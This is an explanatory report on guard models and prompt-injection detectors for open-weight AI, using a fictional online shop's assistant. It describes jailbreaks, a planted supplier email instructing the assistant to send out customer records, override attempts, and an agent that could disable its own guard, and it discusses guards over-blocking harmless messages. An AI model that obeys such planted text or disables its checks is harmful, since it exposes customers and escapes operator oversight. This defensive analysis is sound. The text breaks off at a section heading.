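# Guard models for open-weight AI: protecting honest deployments from jailbreaks and prompt injection

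## Whom a guard model can protect, and from whom

A guard model is an AI model that screens what goes into or comes out of another AI model. It takes a piece of text, such as a customer's message or a draft reply, and returns a label. The software around it uses that label to pass the text on, block it or refer it to a person. Companies that run chatbots on their own servers commonly use such filters, and some developers publish guard models that anyone can use.

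An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. Weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that a model uses to turn input into output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a scale of access to models. Anthropic's customers can send requests to Claude 4 but can't download it, while anybody can download Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1 and run it themselves. Most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense, because the developer withholds the training code and data.

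Whoever controls the computer a model runs on decides whether a guard model runs with it. Anthropic can put filters around Claude that customers cannot disable, but Meta cannot do the same for a copy of Llama on someone else's computer. A guard therefore cannot stop a person who downloads a model in order to misuse it, though it can still help a person who downloads one for an honest purpose and expects other people to attack it.

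### Two attacks on a shop

An online shop might download an open-weight model and build an assistant around it. The assistant answers customers in a chat window, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. It also reads suppliers' emails about prices and deliveries, and updates the stock records from them. The shop is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the model's weights and builds the application around them.

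A customer might try to talk the assistant into giving a refund that the shop's rules forbid, or into revealing another customer's address. This is a jailbreak, an attempt by a user to make a model do what its operator or developer has forbidden. Somebody else might send the shop an email that looks like a supplier's price list but tells the assistant to send customer records to an outside address. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in an email, web page, file or record so that a model reading it will obey them. The customers in the chat window aren't involved, and the shop's staff may never open the email.

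The shop is fictional, but large companies have built similar systems. According to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to build the customer-service agent it launched in 2025.

The shop can place a guard at four points in the assistant's work:

- User prompt: the guard checks the customer's message before the main model receives it.
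- Tool output: a tool is a program that the assistant can call, such as the order database or the mailbox, and its output is the text that it returns. The guard checks a supplier's email before the main model reads it. A guard specialised in finding planted instructions is an injection detector.
- Proposed action: the main model asks to issue a refund or send a message, and the guard checks the request before the software carries it out.
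- Final answer: the guard checks the reply before the customer sees it.

A guard at one of these points does little to protect the others. If the shop screens only its customers' messages, the suppliers' emails reach the main model unchecked. If it screens only final answers, a forbidden refund may go out before the guard checks anything.

### Right and wrong verdicts

A guard scores the text and compares the score with a cut-off, called the threshold, to reach its verdict. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with illustrative counts for a week in which the shop's assistant receives 1,000 messages, 20 of them attacks.

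| | Guard flags the message | Guard lets the message through |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (20) | Caught attack: 16 | Missed attack: 4 |
| Harmless message (980) | False alarm: 49 | Correct pass: 931 |

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of attacks that the guard flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the guard wrongly flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. A reader needs both rates because a guard could detect 100% of attacks by flagging every message, which would make the shop unusable. Neither rate gives the share of alarms that are genuine. That share is 16 out of 65 this week, about a quarter, because harmless messages far outnumber attacks.

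### Who can switch the guard off

Four parties affect what the assistant does: the developer who trained the model, the operator who runs it, the user who types to it, and the third party whose text it reads. They differ in whether they can switch the guard off and whether they want it on.

The developer usually wants the guard on, if only to protect its own reputation, but cannot make anyone run it once the weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this loss of control with two OpenAI models. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines. A developer in this position can do little more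 than publish a guard next to the model and recommend it.

As the operator, the shop's owner can remove the guard by changing a few lines of code. But the owner has good reasons to keep it, because the shop pays for wrongful refunds and must answer to customers whose addresses leak.

Users can send messages to the assistant but cannot change the software behind it. Most have no opinion about the guard and will notice it only when it blocks something harmless. A user who attempts a jailbreak wants the guard gone but cannot remove it. A third-party author has even less access. The sender of the false price list, for example, controls only the text of one email.

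A guard model can help only if whoever can remove it wants it to work. How much it helps then depends on its detection rate and its false-alarm rate.

The rule also explains a remark by Casper and colleagues that can look contradictory. They write that input and output filters "can be very valuable to release alongside open-weight models" and, in the same sentence, that users with access to the model can trivially disable them. By "users" they mean people who hold the weights, which includes the shop but not its customers. Holders who want a filter can benefit from it, but it offers no protection against holders who would disable it. Casper and colleagues were looking for safeguards with distinct implications for open-weight release, so they left output filters out of their 16 open problems because closed models use them too and holders of open weights can disable them.

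Public weights also change what the guard protects. If the guard blocks a customer's request for text that the shop forbids, the customer can download the same model and ask again without a guard. The shop's guard therefore does little to keep the model's general knowledge and skills from a determined person. It protects the things the shop has added that don't come with the download, namely its customer records, its power to issue refunds and its reputation.

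### Five cases

A guard model can most clearly protect a company that serves customers through an application, as the shop does. Only the company can remove the guard, and it wants the guard to work. The attackers are customers or outsiders who can only supply text. A guard can help against both jailbreaks and planted instructions.

Suppose a person runs an AI agent, a model that uses tools and acts with little supervision, on their own laptop. They ask it to compare prices across several websites, and an attacker has planted instructions in a page they wrote for one of those sites. The laptop's owner is both operator and user and could switch the guard off at any moment, but the attacker has no access to the laptop. The guard therefore helps, provided that the agent can't change the guard's settings. If the agent can edit any file on the machine, one planted instruction that the guard misses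 could lead the agent to disable it. The guard would not stop the owner from putting the agent to a forbidden use, because the owner can switch it off.

An honest operator who never installs a guard meets the rule's test but still has no protection. This case is easy to overlook because discussions of open weights focus on people who remove safeguards. A company that rents access to a hosted model may get the provider's filters automatically, but one that downloads weights gets only the filters it sets up. The company may not know that suitable guards exist, or it may have tried one and dropped it because of false alarms. Bengio and colleagues note more generally that effective safeguards do not ensure safety on their own, because their adoption varies across developers and settings.

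The people who can remove the guard may include an insider, such as a technician with access to the shop's server, who may not want it to work even though the shop does. The technician can switch the guard off, lower its sensitivity or query the main model directly. The shop has to rely on the same safeguards as for any important system: giving few people access, having a second person approve changes, and keeping logs that the technician cannot edit. Access matters more than job title, so the guard works against a member of staff who can reach the assistant only through the chat window, just as it does against a customer.

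The last case is the malicious downloader, who is the operator and wants no guard. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu at a few thousand dollars of computing. That money goes toward undoing refusals the developer trained into the weights, whereas a separate guard costs nothing to remove because the downloader can choose not to run it.

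Safeguards still offer some protection against people who are only mildly motivated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) lists three uses for safeguards released alongside a model: preventing accidental harm, hindering unsophisticated actors, and giving downstream developers something to build into their products. Bengio and colleagues likewise expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. But Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned (further trained) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and an unskilled person can download one of those instead. The third use on the Institute's list, in which an honest operator adds a guard to a product, doesn't have this weakness.

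Developers have to change the model itself before release to defend against malicious downloaders. The UK AI Security Institute found, in research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, that removing harmful material from the training data can be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. This filtering would not protect a shop's assistant from a prompt injection in a false price list, because the assistant needs no knowledge of weapons to forward a list of customers.

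### Honest operators and their responsibilities

This matters because many honest people run open-weight models. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reported on the same House investigation for The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The committees found that American businesses, from tech startups to some of the largest corporations, are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, perform well and are easy to adapt. The investigation's examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, and the shop's assistant also does two of these tasks.

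Three companies are too few to measure overall use, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the use is hard to track. Other figures give only a rough sense of scale. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Many derivatives never go into service, and some exist to remove safeguards, so the count is a better measure of how widely people build on open weights than of how many run an honest application.

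The House committees published their findings as a warning about developers. They fear that Chinese companies shape their models' behavior in ways that ordinary tests may not detect. Guards against jailbreaks and planted instructions address attacks by users and by people who write the content the model reads, so an operator who shares the committees' suspicion would have to deal with it separately, by testing the model or choosing another.

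Having many operators also means that many separate organisations must each decide about safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. It was written jointly by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the name under which Zhipu now trades. It says that open-weight models "shift the burden of risk management downstream to users and communities", and recommends that companies that adapt, host or deploy a model have their own governance, since the developer's controls do not come with the weights. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in others sharing that burden. But the framework also calls for developers to address risk earlier, when they choose training data, and to suspend a release when the risk is unacceptable.

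Tse and colleagues closely follow the UK institute on guard models. They say that anyone with the weights can disable the guards, but that guards still prevent some accidents, deter unsophisticated actors and give downstream developers a starting point. Elsewhere, the framework treats deployment-stage controls as unavailable once the weights are released. That is true for Z.AI, but the shop has full control of its own deployment. Their description of guards covers only the prompt and the response, while the shop also needs guards to cover the supplier's email and the refund.

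The framework contains another reason for an honest operator to run a separate guard, though it does not present it as one. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals even when the operator means no harm and uses ordinary data. A shop that fine-tunes its assistant on old customer chats to teach it the product range may end up with a model that is easier to jailbreak than the one it downloaded. This training does not change the guard, which has its own weights.

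The shop also has to keep that guard up to date. Tse and colleagues point out that a company hosting a closed model can roll out a correction to every customer at once, whereas a correction to open weights works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Likewise, a better version of a published guard model doesn't help the shop until someone there installs it.

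## How guard models judge prompts and answers

Most open guard models are language models fine-tuned to produce a label instead of a reply. Meta released an early one, Llama Guard, in December 2023, and many later guards keep its method but change one part. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes that method.

### One message through Llama Guard

Suppose a customer writes to the shop's assistant: "My neighbour keeps stealing my parcels. How can I break into his garage and get them back?" The shop's software puts this message into a template and sends the whole template to the guard. The template has four parts:

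- Task: an instruction to check either the user's messages or the assistant's.
- Categories: a numbered list of harms, with a description of what each one covers. Meta's original list has violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm.
- Conversation: the customer's message, with any earlier exchanges.
- Output format: an instruction to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the text is unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

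The guard continues this text as any language model would. For the garage message, it should write "unsafe" and then "O3", the code for criminal planning. The shop's software reads these two lines and might block the message or use the category to choose a response, such as passing a message about self-harm to a member of staff.

An operator can edit the category list without retraining the guard, because the list is part of the input. Inan and colleagues prepared the guard for such edits by altering some of its training examples. In some, they deleted categories that the text did not violate, and in others they deleted every violated category and changed the correct label to "safe". The guard thus learns to label a question about burglary as safe when criminal planning is not on the list.

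To build the training set, Meta took opening prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had published and generated replies with one of its own models. Meta's red team, staff who attack the company's models to find weaknesses, then labelled the prompts and replies. The result was 13,997 prompts with their replies, a small set by later standards. Meta trained the guard on three quarters of them and tested it on the rest.

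### From two tokens to a score

Llama Guard writes its label one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before writing the first token, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher raw score makes a token more likely. Only two of these raw scores matter for the verdict. If u is the raw score for "unsafe" and v is the raw score for "safe", the guard's score s is:

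s = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(v))

Here exp(u) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power u. The score s always lies between 0 and 1. If u is 2.0 and v is 0.5 for the garage message, s is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82. The software flags a message if s is at or above the threshold, so it would flag this one at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. At 0.5 the verdict is whichever label has the higher raw score, so s is useful mainly to an operator who wants a stricter or looser guard than that.

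In Llama Guard's model card, Meta describes in words how to turn the first token's probability into a probability of "unsafe", with a threshold that the operator chooses. The formula comes from Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) in *Shieldstral*, the technical report on a guard model by the French company Mistral. They apply it to the tokens "yes" and "no", with a threshold of 0.5.

Developers usually condense a guard's test results into one number, F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

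F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

In the shop's illustrative week, a precision of 25% and a detection rate of 80% give an F1 of 38%. On a test set in which half the messages are attacks, a guard with the same detection rate and false-positive rate would have a precision of 94% and an F1 of 86%. Public test sets tend to contain a far higher share of harmful messages than a shop's inbox, so a guard with a high F1 on them may still give the shop many false alarms.

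Inan and colleagues used a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect guard. On Meta's own test set, which shared its categories and labellers with the training data, Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts and 0.953 on answers, against 0.764 and 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation service. Both scored lower on ToxicChat, a public set of real conversations with a chatbot, where Llama Guard got 0.626 and OpenAI's service 0.588. On OpenAI's published test set, Llama Guard was slightly behind, at 0.847 against 0.856.

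### Screening the prompt or the answer

A harmless question can get a harmful answer. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from a zoo. A guard that checks only prompts would pass this exchange, but one that checks the answer should flag it as criminal planning.

The garage message, by contrast, is a harmful request, but a well-trained assistant would probably decline to help with a burglary, suggest calling the police and offer to trace the parcels. A prompt guard would block the message before the assistant could reply, whereas an answer guard would let the reply through. Answer guards also have an advantage against jailbreaks, because they examine what the attack produced rather than how the customer worded it.

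NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which includes Meta's description of the fourth Llama Guard, reports the same trade-off from internal tests. Screening prompts reduced safety violations more than screening answers did, but it also raised the refusal rate more. Meta recommends screening both for additional security.

People who build test sets also disagree about whether borderline prompts are harmful. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guards from Alibaba and compares how several guards perform on public test sets. The guards' verdicts and the test sets' labels differed more for prompts than for answers. The team suspects that some test sets follow a "trust-but-verify" approach, in which a borderline prompt may pass because the model will probably answer it safely, while others follow a "prevent-at-source" approach and label the same prompt harmful.

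The two kinds of screening also differ in delay. A prompt guard delays the start of the reply by its own running time, unless the operator sends the prompt to the guard and the main model simultaneously and stops the reply if the guard flags the prompt. Stepanov and Smechov (2026), in *Opir*, timed several guards on texts of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words. A version of Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters typically took 91 milliseconds, a delay few customers would notice. Two older guards with 7 billion parameters, WildGuard and PolyGuard-Qwen, took 243 and 309 milliseconds.

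An answer guard can cause a much longer wait because it needs an answer to judge. If the main model takes eight seconds to write a reply and the guard checks only the finished text, the customer sees no reply for a little over eight seconds.

### Answers that appear as the model writes them

Many chat applications avoid that wait by streaming, which means showing each word as the model produces it. The operator must then decide how often to run the guard. *SentGuard* (2026) describes checking after every token and checking once at the end as the two extremes. Checking after every token can stop an answer almost immediately, but the guard runs hundreds of times and often has to judge half a sentence. With a single check at the end, the guard has the full context, but the customer has already read the whole answer. *SentGuard* proposes checking at the end of each sentence, which the software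 holds back until it passes.

Running an ordinary guard this way takes a lot of computation. The Qwen Team simulated an operator who resubmits the whole answer so far every 32 tokens. The guard processes 1,760 tokens in total for a 320-token answer and 6,720 for a 640-token answer, so doubling the answer's length nearly quadruples the work.

The team therefore built a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that reads each token once. It adds two small classifiers to the last layer of a language model, one to label the prompt and one to label each new token of the answer. It flags an answer only when two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe, so that a single mislabeled token doesn't trigger it. Its F1 score was about two points lower than that of the ordinary version, which classifies the whole text at once.

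The Qwen Team also tested whether the guard flags unsafe content in time. Human annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the guard's first flag fell in that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. The task was harder when the text included the main model's reasoning before its answer, and the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases. Even a flag in the right sentence can come too late, for example if the sentence contains another customer's address and the first half is already on the screen.

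*Predict, Don't React* (2026) introduces StreamGuard, a guard that reads an unfinished answer and predicts whether the likely continuations will be harmful, so it can stop the answer before the harmful part appears. StreamGuard missed fewer unsafe answers and intervened on time more often than a comparable guard trained to find the point where an answer becomes unsafe. But because it acts on a forecast, it may cut off an answer that would have ended harmlessly.

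### Harmful content and attempts to manipulate

A customer who tells the assistant to disregard its rules and refund a used kettle is attempting a jailbreak, but the message fits none of Llama Guard's categories, so a guard that labels harmful content could correctly call it "safe". The garage message asks for something harmful without trying to manipulate the assistant. An operator who installs a guard against one of these problems may have no protection against the other.

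Developers distinguish jailbreaks from harmful content in several ways. Llama Guard 4 has no category for jailbreaks, and NVIDIA's page refers operators to a separate Meta model, Llama Prompt Guard 2, to detect them. Qwen3Guard has eight categories of harmful content and a ninth, for prompts only, that covers explicit attempts to override the model's instructions. Opir scores toxic language and jailbreaks as separate tasks. Injection detectors check documents and tool outputs for manipulation.

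A guard can itself be manipulated, because a language model may obey instructions in the text it is supposed to check. Inan and colleagues warned of this in 2023, and NVIDIA's page repeats the warning for Llama Guard 4. Stepanov and Smechov put decoy instructions in some of Opir's training examples to teach it to ignore such instructions.

### Llama Guard 4 and the limits of a fixed list

Developers have since changed where guards get their policies, how they produce training data and how much computation each verdict takes. The table lists five guards that operators can download.

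| Guard | Parameters | Input | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, April 2025) | 12 billion | Prompts and answers; text and images | "Safe", or "unsafe" with category codes | Data from Llama Guard 3, plus multilingual and multi-image examples; about three text examples to each one with images |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, October 2025) | 20 or 120 billion | A written policy and the text to judge | Reasoning and a verdict | OpenAI's gpt-oss models, further trained to label text under a supplied policy |
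| Opir (Knowledgator and Wordcab, May 2026) | 32 million in the smallest version's base model | Prompts and answers; a list of labels | A score for each label | About 214,000 to 1.1 million examples, depending on the version |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (Astroware AI, July 2026) | 0.8 or 4 billion | Prompts only | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a policy category and confidence | 1.26 million records generated from written policies |
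| Shieldstral (Mistral, August 2026) | 3 billion | A yes-or-no question and the text or image to judge | One score | 54.1 million examples, mostly from public datasets |

Llama Guard 4 is the closest to the 2023 design. It has fourteen categories, including privacy, defamation and elections. In Meta's own test on English answers, it detected 69% of harmful ones and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Its detection rate was 4 points higher than Llama Guard 3's, and its false-positive rate was 3 points lower. In Meta's test on seven other languages, it detected 43% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones.

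A fixed list also leaves open where each category begins. Qwen3Guard marks borderline text as "controversial" and lets the operator decide whether to treat it as safe or unsafe. The Qwen Team scored the same judgments from the 8-billion-parameter guard both ways. Treating controversial prompts as safe rather than unsafe raised F1 on ToxicChat from 68.9% to 82.8%, but lowered it from 91.4% to 76.0% on Aegis, a test set with stricter labels.

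### Policies that the operator writes

Some guards let an operator write a policy in plain language instead of choosing between a strict and a loose setting. gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, and gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary classifier, which is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples. Changing an ordinary classifier's policy therefore requires new labels and new training. OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

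Suppose the shop's policy includes the rule "Flag any message that asks about an order placed by somebody else." A customer writes, "My sister ordered me a lamp for my birthday. Has it been sent yet?" The sister placed the order, so a guard that applies the rule correctly flags the message. The shop later notices that it is turning away people who are waiting for presents, so it changes the rule to "Flag any message that asks for another customer's name, address or payment details." The customer asked for none of these, so the guard should now let the same message through.

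The shop changed a verdict by editing the policy's text, without retraining the model. But the new sentence would also allow a message asking whether a former partner's parcel arrived on Tuesday, and the answer could reveal when the partner was at home. Before adopting a new policy, the shop should test it on old messages whose correct verdicts it already knows.

In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI reports that the larger model applies such policies with 46.3% accuracy and the smaller one with 43.6%. These figures look poor partly because OpenAI gives the model several policies at once and counts a text as correct only if the model's label is right under every policy. If there were five policies and errors under each were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score about 47%. OpenAI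 does not give the number of policies, so readers cannot calculate the accuracy on a single policy from the published figures. The measure also combines missed violations with false alarms.

It is more useful for comparing models on the same test. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 43.2% with reasoning on, and the internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. The two gpt-oss models scored about 32% before their extra training, so the training clearly helped.

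OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It also says the model can need a lot of time and computing, which makes it hard to run on everything that passes through a large platform. Internally, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what gets the slower check. The report warns that the model's written reasoning can contain invented material and may not reflect the operator's policy, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the guard applied the shop's rule.

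Shieldstral does not write out its reasoning. The operator phrases the policy as a yes-or-no question, and the guard computes its score from the raw scores for "yes" and "no". The shop's old policy becomes "Does this message ask about an order placed by somebody else?", and the answer for the lamp message should be yes. The new policy becomes "Does this message ask for another customer's name, address or payment details?", and the answer should be no. The shop has to word its questions so that "yes" always means a violation, or its software will block the wrong messages. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the guard needs a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, which a small business could afford.

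Calvi and colleagues paired the same text with different questions to teach the guard to answer the specific question asked. A text that describes arson might get "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to one about a related harm it does not contain. A guard that had learned only to recognise unpleasant text would wrongly answer "yes" to the second. They also used a language model to rewrite harmless texts so that each rewrite violated one category but not a similar one. On policies absent from the training data, a version trained only on public datasets reached an F1 of 61.1%, and adding the rewritten examples raised this to 84.4%.

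The finished guard averaged 84.9% across text safety tests, the same as the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. On a separate test of unfamiliar policies, it scored 91.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%. Mistral built that test with the pairing technique it had used for training, though with different categories and language models, so the test may have favoured its own guard. The larger model's lead suggests that written reasoning, greater size or both still help when a policy is new. Operators who need an answer within a fraction of a second may accept the lower score on unfamiliar policies.

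### Training data generated from written policies

Astroware AI, the developer of HaloGuard, wrote policies before training the guard and had language models generate training examples from them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) credits the idea to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, guards whose weights Anthropic has not released. Training fixes the policies in the guard, so an operator who wants different ones has to retrain it.

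Of the 46 policies, 29 describe harmful requests and 17 describe ordinary harmless ones, and together they have 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers generated harmless requests that use much of the same vocabulary. For example, a request for help with arson has a counterpart about investigating a fire, so the guard can't tell them apart just by reacting to the word "accelerant". About 65% of the training records are harmless, which is meant to reduce false alarms. This is important for a shop that sells kitchen knives or drain cleaner.

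Across seven public test sets of prompts, the 0.8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 90.9%. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The larger version's average F1 is about one point higher, but *HaloGuard 1.0* gives inconsistent error rates for it. The false-positive rate is 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another, and the miss rate is given as 9.6% or 7.7%. It is therefore unclear whether the larger version produces fewer false alarms or fewer misses than the smaller one.

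Astroware also reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent errors and concluded that the test set had the wrong label in just over half of them. For example, the test set counts "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. With Astroware's corrections, the smaller version's miss rate falls to 3.1%. The objection is reasonable, but Astroware decided the disputed cases by its own policies, and a company with stricter rules could agree with the original labels.

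The comparison with competitors is also less decisive than it looks. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists the largest Qwen3Guard at an average of 86.2% with the strict setting, which treats every controversial prompt as unsafe. The Qwen Team reports 90.0% on the same seven test sets by choosing the better setting for each one. That figure is generous, because an operator cannot choose a setting after seeing the correct answers, but the strict setting alone understates what the guard can do.

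HaloGuard has a more serious problem with some languages. The smaller version wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in a group of Indian and Nepali languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. The larger version wrongly flagged 60.7% and 52.6%. At these rates, a shop using either version would block more than half of the harmless messages that customers in Mumbai or Bangkok wrote in their own languages.

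### Small encoders built for speed

Opir gives up text generation altogether. It is an encoder, a model that turns text into numbers without writing any. The operator supplies a message and a list of labels, such as "harassment" or "instruction override", and the encoder processes them together in one pass. It then computes a raw score a for each label and converts it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a))

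The software assigns every label whose probability reaches the threshold, so one message can receive several labels or none. To choose between safe and unsafe, Opir instead compares the two labels, much as Llama Guard does. Because the labels are part of the input, an operator can add new ones, but a short label can't include exceptions the way a written policy can.

Stepanov and Smechov generated most of the training data from a list of 996 labels, which includes harmless contexts such as medical information and defensive security. They had language models write unsafe prompts and revise them until existing guards missed them. A panel of three other models checked that the revised prompts were still unsafe. The set also contains harmless examples on sensitive subjects and translations into 23 languages.

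The most accurate version of Opir averaged a macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless items) of 0.8045 on twelve tests. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3, which has 8 billion parameters, scored practically the same, with an average of 0.8061. Stepanov and Smechov write in their conclusion that Opir has the highest average, but their table shows Nemotron slightly ahead.

They also describe every version of Opir as at least ten times faster than the NVIDIA guard, but on texts of 1,024 tokens only the smallest version was. It took 9 milliseconds, compared with about 98 for NVIDIA's guard. The most accurate version took about 26, which makes it nearly four times faster than NVIDIA's. The smallest version's average macro F1 was much lower, at 0.6238, and it scored 0.04 on the jailbreak test, against 0.66 for the most accurate version. A shop worried about jailbreaks would therefore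 do better to use the most accurate version, even though it takes 17 milliseconds longer.

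## How detectors look for instructions planted in documents and tool outputs

Llama Guard and its successors look for harmful content, but a planted instruction can be harmless in itself. "Delete file 13" is an ordinary request from the file's owner. It becomes an attack when a stranger writes it in an email that the owner has asked an assistant to summarise, because the owner never requested the deletion.

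Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. Most earlier work on prompt attacks had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues showed that text planted in a web page or an email could take control of somebody else's assistant, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat. They explained that a model which retrieves documents receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, which makes the two hard to tell apart. They compared letting a model process untrusted text to running a stranger's program. They also noticed that some applications did not apply their input filters to retrieved text.

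*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as text in a tool output that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. By this definition, a detector needs to know the user's request to identify an injection, but many detectors receive only the text.

### A small detector, step by step

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* describes two such detectors, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Both are encoders built on Microsoft's DeBERTa models, and both label a text "benign" or "malicious". The input is the bare text, without a list of categories, a policy or the earlier conversation. If the shop's assistant opens a supplier's email of 1,200 tokens, the check has four steps:

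1. The software cuts the email into windows of at most 512 tokens, the most that the detector can process at once. This email fills two windows and part of a third.
2. The detector scores each window separately. The score is the probability of the label "malicious". Meta reports that a full window takes the larger version 92 milliseconds and the smaller one 19 on a data-centre graphics processor, and the windows can run in parallel.
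3. The software keeps the highest score, because one planted sentence is enough to make an email dangerous. If the scores are 0.02, 0.91 and 0.05, it keeps 0.91. The average would be 0.33, and the attack would pass at a threshold of 0.5.
4. If the highest score reaches the threshold, the software drops the email or stops the task and asks a person.

Using the highest window score as the document's score makes false alarms more likely in long documents. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows and its errors are independent, a harmless supplier's catalogue that fills 20 windows has an 18% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰).

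*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a study of detectors for agents, counts a task as blocked whether the software drops a harmless tool output or asks a person about it. If the software drops a genuine price list, the shop's assistant may leave old prices in the stock records without anyone noticing. Asking a person gets the prices updated, but somebody has to read the email.

### Training examples and ordinary commands

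Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on harmless web text, ordinary prompts and instructions for language models, and known jailbreaks and injections. It added injections it generated itself and attacks from red-teaming earlier versions. An example counts as malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it asks for anything harmful or is likely to work.

This definition is narrower than Kale and Vishwanath's, and Meta chose it after trying a broader one. The first Prompt Guard had a separate "injection" label for text that might lead a model to follow an unintended instruction. The sample text for this label in Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* is an instruction to recommend one product over all others. A seller might plant that instruction in a product page, but a shop owner might also type it when asking for help with an advertisement. Meta removed the label from the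 second version because it found the objective "too broad to be useful".

Meta also changed the training objective to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. If b is the detector's raw score for "benign" and m its raw score for "malicious", the energy E of an example is:

E = −log(exp(b) + exp(m))

Raw scores of 9 and −3 give an energy of about −9, while 3 and −1 give about −3. Both pairs give "benign" a probability of at least 98%, but the first pair is far more extreme. Meta penalises large negative energies on harmless examples, which makes the detector less likely to fit those examples too closely. On Meta's private test of English jailbreaks, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard to 97.5% for the larger new version. Meta credits the new objective for most of this gain. The test did not cover instructions planted in business documents.

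Business documents are difficult for detectors because they are full of legitimate commands. Some are addressed to human readers, such as Kale and Vishwanath's example, "Please bring your laptop to Thursday's workshop". Others are meant for the assistant and help it do its job. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker and receives advice to simplify complex sentences. A detector that treats every instruction as an attack would block that advice.

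Text with no commands can cause false alarms too. Liu found that a detector called PIGuard gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a one-line record confirming that a password had changed. Liu's general explanation is that detectors work best on text whose form resembles their training examples, and a database record looks little like prose. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on text from the operator's own application. The shop could use old supplier emails and order records for this.

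Other designs give the detector more information than the text itself:

| Design | Input | Output | Access needed to the main model | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only detector | The tool output | A score | None | The user's request and where the text came from |
| Detector with source labels | The tool output and labels for its origin | A score | None | The user's request |
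| Task-aware judge | The user's request, with the tool output or a proposed action | A score or verdict, sometimes with a reason | None for tool outputs; otherwise its proposed actions | Any wishes the user has not stated |
| Attention classifier | The main model's attention between the tool output and the request | One of three classes | Attention maps, which require the weights | What the model goes on to do |
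| Activation probe | The main model's internal state after reading the tool output | A score | Internal activations, which require the weights | Which sentence raised the score |
| Reasoning check | The user's request and the agent's reasoning and actions | A verdict with an explanation | Written reasoning and tool calls, but not the weights | Anything the agent doesn't write down |

### One supplier email, with and without the request

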